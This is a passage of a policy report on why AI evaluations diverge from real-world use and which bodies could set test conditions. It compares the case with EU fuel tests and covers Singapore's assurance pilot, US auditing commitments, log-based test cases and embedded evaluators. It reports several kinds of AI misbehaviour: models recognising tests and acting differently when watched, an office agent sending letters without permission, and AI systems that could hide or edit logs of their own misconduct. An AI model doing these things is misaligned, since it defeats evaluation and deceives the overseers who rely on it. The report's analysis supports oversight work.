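An invented example shows how recognition can distort a result. Suppose the office agent sends a letter without permission in 10% of real cases but in only 2% of the cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test cases and treats the rest as real, the measured rate will be 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%, or 3.6%. Adding more cases of the same kind would make this figure more precise without correcting the error. The provider can't apply a standard correction, because the test might overstate the rate for another model.

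Developers could report how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts, Anthropic linked its Mythos 5.2 model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. By cheema's account, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that recognition changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI has begun directly tracking the difference between behaviour in tests and in use, which is the better approach for a company that can observe both.

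Test recognition is probably a smaller problem for tests of plain ability. Recognising a test won't help an agent read a badly scanned CV. The problem is greatest for conduct the agent could easily change, such as whether it asks before sending a letter.

### Which cause the evidence supports

The largest gaps between test results and results in use came from wrong descriptions of the deployment context. Epic's first test did not account for when a doctor needs the warning, and the medical exam questions left out the patient who has to ask. Both tests differed from actual use from the start, so later changes in the context are unlikely to be the main explanation.

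Poor sampling is also a well-supported explanation. It fits the low consistency of agents across repeated runs and probably part of the variation in Epic's first model between hospitals. An average over several sites can hide such variation, as with the pooled hiring audits under New York's Local Law 144. The simulated patients in the Oxford study are a borderline case because the researchers correctly included a user in the description, but the simulated users weren't a good sample of real ones.

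This section has much less evidence on changes that happen after the test. Wong and colleagues warn that doctors may order more antibiotics and cultures once a model starts alerting them, which would alter the data used to judge it. They checked for this and found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones. But they followed each site for two to about 17 months, and all four had already been using the old model's alerts. A study would need to follow a product for longer, ideally from before its introduction, to show how quickly test results go out of date. Changes after the test could matter much more for an agent that stores its users' preferences than they did for the sepsis model.

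A model's recognition of a test can distort the result even if the description and the sample are right and nothing changes later, so it fits none of the three causes. The best check is to compare test results with records of actual use, which usually only the provider or the deployer has. NIST's ARIA pilot compared three kinds of test with each other but had no such records.

These studies can't show how often tests mislead in general, because researchers tend to study products they already doubt, and a hospital that finds its software works as promised has little reason to publish the result. They do suggest that a tester with a small budget should begin by trying the product with a few users. If 30 people had tried the Oxford scenarios with a chatbot and about ten had named a relevant condition, the 95% confidence interval would have run from roughly 16% to 50%. That range is wide, but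 it would have been enough to show that 94.9% was the wrong figure for people using the chatbot.

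## Other parties that could set the test conditions

A provider with a good test result has little reason to run another test that might go worse, and an employer that has already paid for a product may not want to find problems with it. Either could try the product with 30 users, but neither is required to. A regulator could set one test for all products of the same type, independent testers could work with deployers on site, or test cases could come from records of actual use. Governments and companies have tried versions of all three, and the longest trial comes from outside AI.

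### One test for every carmaker

European regulators prescribe how carmakers measure fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. Manufacturers run the test in a laboratory, and buyers see the fuel figure on a label. Until 2017, new models went through the New European Driving Cycle. According to the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Gap between reported and actual fuel economy higher than ever before*, this test dates from the 1980s and was originally meant to measure air pollutants, not fuel use.

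Every manufacturer ran the same test, so buyers could compare cars, but the figures were a poor guide to fuel bills. *Discrepancy between official fuel consumption figures and the real world* (Aistrop, 2017) reported research by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) that put the gap between official and real-world consumption in Europe at 42%. The gap had more than quadrupled since 2001 and cost the average motorist £350 a year in extra fuel.

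Researchers quoted by the Global Fuel Economy Initiative thought that changes in drivers' behaviour couldn't explain the growing gap, and that manufacturers were probably optimising their cars for the test. *From laboratory to road* (2014) likewise found that manufacturers appeared to be using flexibilities that the rules permitted, so the official figures could improve faster than the cars did without anyone breaking a rule. ICCT (2017) examined data on more than 1.5 million cars and found that the gap had also grown in the United States, China and Japan, though more slowly than in the EU.

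Europe then switched to the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has a more dynamic driving pattern. It became mandatory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. In *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, ICCT expected the WLTP to cut the gap by about half. Figures in ICCT's *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (2024) suggest that it cut the gap by more than that. These figures cover combustion and hybrid cars. The last row below uses ICCT's factor of 1.21 to convert between the two tests.

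| Year and test | Official CO2 (g/km) | Real-world CO2 (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, old test | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2022, old-test equivalent | 118 | 162 | 37% |
| 2022, new test | about 143 | 162 | about 13% |

On the old scale, official emissions fell by 19.5% over those 13 years, while emissions on the road fell by 5.8%. Switching to the new test removed about two-thirds of the 2022 gap between official and on-road emissions, although the cars were the same.

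The improvement may not last. The Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025), which uses fuel-card data, reports that the gap for petrol and diesel cars has been growing again since 2022. For electric cars, official energy use is falling while actual use is rising.

The regulator itself can describe the context wrongly, as happened with plug-in hybrids. In 2023 they emitted about five times their official value on the road, according to a later ICCT report, mainly because the official method overestimated how much people drive on electricity. Suppose a car emits 180 g/km on petrol and nothing on electricity. If the regulator assumes that owners drive 85% of their kilometres on electricity, the official figure is 27 g/km. If they drive only 25% on electricity, the car emits 135 g/km, and more careful laboratory work would not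 correct the error. According to the Dutch report, a revised assumption about electric driving should narrow the gap.

Regulators can revise such assumptions because they now have data from the road. New cars have had to carry on-board fuel meters since 2021. According to the European Environment Agency, EU law requires the Commission to use the readings to check that official values stay representative. On-road tests for nitrogen oxides have been compulsory since 2016. ICCT (2016) recommended the same tests for CO2, along with random checks of production cars by independent bodies, which US rules already required.

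### Comparability and tuning

A fixed test lets buyers compare products and authorities track progress over the years, but it also lets manufacturers tune their products to the test. Changing the test makes this tuning harder, but results from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable, so the ICCT needed a conversion factor to compare 2022 with 2009.

A regulator could face the same trade-off if it set a common test for software that ranks job applicants. The regulator might prescribe the share of scanned CVs, the share of applicants returning from a career break and how many CVs the recruiter reads. Every provider would then report a comparable number, and none could leave returning nurses out of the description.

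The main objection is that providers would tune their products to the test, as carmakers did. AI testers can partly prevent this by publishing the proportions but keeping the CVs secret and replacing them every year. Providers could still tune to the right proportions, which would improve their products, but would struggle to tune to particular CVs, which would make the scores misleading. NIST's new evaluation programme already withholds its data for that reason. Someone would still have to compare the scores with results in use, because otherwise nobody would notice when the proportions went out of date.

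Test conditions are harder to set for office agents than for cars because office agents do thousands of different jobs, and a regulator can write common tests for only a few of them. Recruitment is a good candidate because it is common, recognisable and already on the AI Act's high-risk list. A regulator would also have to work much faster than regulators did for cars, where a test from the 1980s stayed in use until 2017.

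### Testers at the deployer's side

Singapore has tried sending testers to the organisations that use AI. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to the foundation's summary of *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot matched 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, based in Singapore and eight other places. The applications were already real products, unlike the chatbots in NIST's ARIA pilot, which their developers had tuned to NIST's scenarios.

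The foundation's brochure for the pilot lists an airport assistant, a tool for investigating money laundering, a bank's internal chatbot and software that summarises medical reports, among others. TechNode Global counts ten industries, including human resources.

The pilot tested whole applications instead of the models inside them, partly because a clinic can tolerate fewer errors than a customer-service desk. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. This suggests that the step from a description to a test may be hard to automate.

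It also makes the method expensive. The foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* page puts the work at "hundreds of hours" but doesn't give a cost. If the total was 600 hours, each application took about 35, or roughly a week of one specialist's time. A bank can easily afford that, but an employer with 40 staff and a monthly subscription for its office agent probably won't pay for it.

The pilot is good evidence that deployers and outside testers can work together, but weaker evidence that the resulting tests predict how applications will perform afterwards. The foundation published its findings on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch, which left little time to observe that performance.

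A sceptic would also point out that the deployer still chooses which application to submit and which staff the tester meets. The employer in the running example could offer its agent for testing in the finance department, where nobody ranks applicants. A deployer that keeps the result inside the organisation has little reason to do this, because it would mostly be fooling itself. But if the employer uses the result to reassure applicants or an authority, the tester needs the right to look in other departments, or at least to report that it couldn't.

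Singapore's follow-up should reduce the cost. In *What's next*, the AI Verify Foundation describes a consultation on a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications, and plans for open-source tools and possibly an "assurance clinic". The first members of the next group have already signed up. The kit initially covers four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. None of these clearly includes unfair ranking of applicants, so an employer could test for all four and still not know whether its system ranks the returning parents unfairly.

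### The auditors promised in the United States

Under a US accord, outside auditors will work with developers instead of deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the White House published in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. None of the listed commitments specifies test conditions, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

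For now, the companies are largely deciding the details themselves. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document in which OpenAI names four areas for outside assessment. Under the document's definitions, a claim about a model's safety should state the risks and conditions it covers, along with its assumptions and limits. OpenAI also wants authorised testing under realistic operating conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls. Together, these requests come close to asking for a description of the deployment context, although OpenAI, the company being assessed, chose the areas.

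Assessors can still question a company's choices. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research organisation Transluce says it will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment tests. An assessor who is allowed to criticise a test's scope has much more influence than one who only checks that staff ran the test correctly.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims that an outsider could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. These gaps are a good reason not to treat an auditor's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to delay auditing, since assessors who publish the conditions of their tests would help develop the missing methods.

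Other efforts deal with who can see the test and who must commission it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google can't see the outside evaluator's prompts, which makes it much harder to tune a model to them. It also reports that, from 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The audits are unlikely to cover the employer's recruiter, because they concern the developers' own models and safety practices.

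### Test cases from records of use

Logs contain requests that test designers did not think of. A developer can use the logs to estimate what people do with a product, or turn individual records into test cases.

Software can estimate the mix of uses by reading each conversation, removing names, writing a short description of the task and grouping similar descriptions. Staff see the groups and their sizes instead of the conversations. The office agent's provider might learn this way that 3% of requests involve comparing job applicants, a use the agent's manual doesn't mention. It could then reweight its test results to match each use's share of requests.

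To make a test case, the developer takes a recorded conversation up to the user's last request, has a new model respond, and grades the response. For an agent, the developer also has to restore the mailbox and calendar to their state at the time and make sure no real emails are sent. The method works best for one step at a time. If the new model answers differently from the old one, the user's next recorded message may no longer make sense, and a simulated user has to replace the recorded one.

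Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI compared six models and found that all of them behaved worse in safety tests than in similar situations in use. This shows the value of such records, because adding more artificial tests could not have revealed the difference. Replayed requests should also be harder for a model to recognise as a test, if the rebuilt tools look real.

Privacy limits what the records can show. Suppose the provider lets its analysts see only groups of at least 100 customers. If 60 employers use the agent for hiring, the analysts would either not see that group or see it only as part of a broader one, such as "comparing documents". A lower minimum would reveal the group but also make individual customers easier to identify. Some providers have promised business customers not to look at their data at all.

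The records also over-represent what a product already does well, because people who get a useless ranking stop asking for one. They rarely show whether the top-ranked applicant turned out to be good at the job. An unreleased product, or an agent that has just gained a new tool, has no relevant records, so someone still has to imagine how it will be used.

### Access to a developer's records

The developer decides which records to keep and who may read them. If outside assessors could read them, they could choose the cases themselves instead of relying on examples the developer picked. METR has proposed a way to better inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. A July 2026 note in its *Updates* outlines what access outside researchers might need to investigate an agent's misbehaviour and how they should share their findings.

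METR, an outside evaluator, has gained some further access to Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR based a review published in October solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

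OpenAI's pilot involves four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study training, evaluations and the company's own use of its models. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has also secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. Without that explanation, readers couldn't tell whether Apollo had found no problems or had been unable to look for them. Many researchers still consider the programme far more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

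Full access wouldn't guarantee reliable records either. METR warned in October that AI systems could start hiding evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should protect their logging tools as they do other critical security systems. An agent that can edit its own log could mislead an assessor even if the company is honest.

### Information, cost and manipulation

| Arrangement | Who holds the information | Who bears the cost | Who could manipulate the result |
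|---|---|---|---|
| Common test | The regulator knows the test, but needs data from use to keep it realistic | Taxpayers for the design, providers for the runs | Providers, by tuning products to the test |
| Testers on site | The deployer and its staff | The deployer, unless a public programme helps | The deployer, by choosing what testers see |
| Records of use | The developer, or a business customer that keeps its own logs | The developer, plus whoever funds outside assessors | The developer, by selecting or redacting records |

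These arrangements have different enough weaknesses that they can be used to check one another. Europe's fuel meters supplement the laboratory test by helping to reveal when cars have been tuned to it. For recruitment software, a regulator could ask providers for the mix of real requests, use it to set the proportions in a common test, and send testers to a few randomly chosen employers to see whether the scores hold there. The regulator would need to choose the employers, whereas under the AI Act's existing procedure for real-world testing, the provider proposes the places.

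This combination would be too expensive for most uses of an office agent. It makes more sense for the few tasks, such as ranking applicants, where mistakes are serious and harm people other than the buyer.

### A say for affected people

Drivers could challenge the official fuel figures because they had their own evidence. ICCT took its real-world figures partly from Spritmonitor, a website where drivers record their fuel use. A rejected job applicant has no comparable record to use as evidence.

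Applicants would therefore have to be involved earlier. For a common test, a regulator could ask them which groups need separate results and how much worse a wrongful rejection is than a poor draft. On-site testers could interview past applicants, or invite people with career breaks to submit their own CVs. Applicants have the least chance to contribute to tests based on records of use, because they appear in those records only as the subject of someone else's request. A provider could at least turn upheld complaints into test cases.

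The common test probably gives affected people the most influence, since one public decision would apply to every employer. But trade associations and large providers have staff to answer consultations, so the regulator would have to seek out people without that support, such as a parent looking for work after two years at home.
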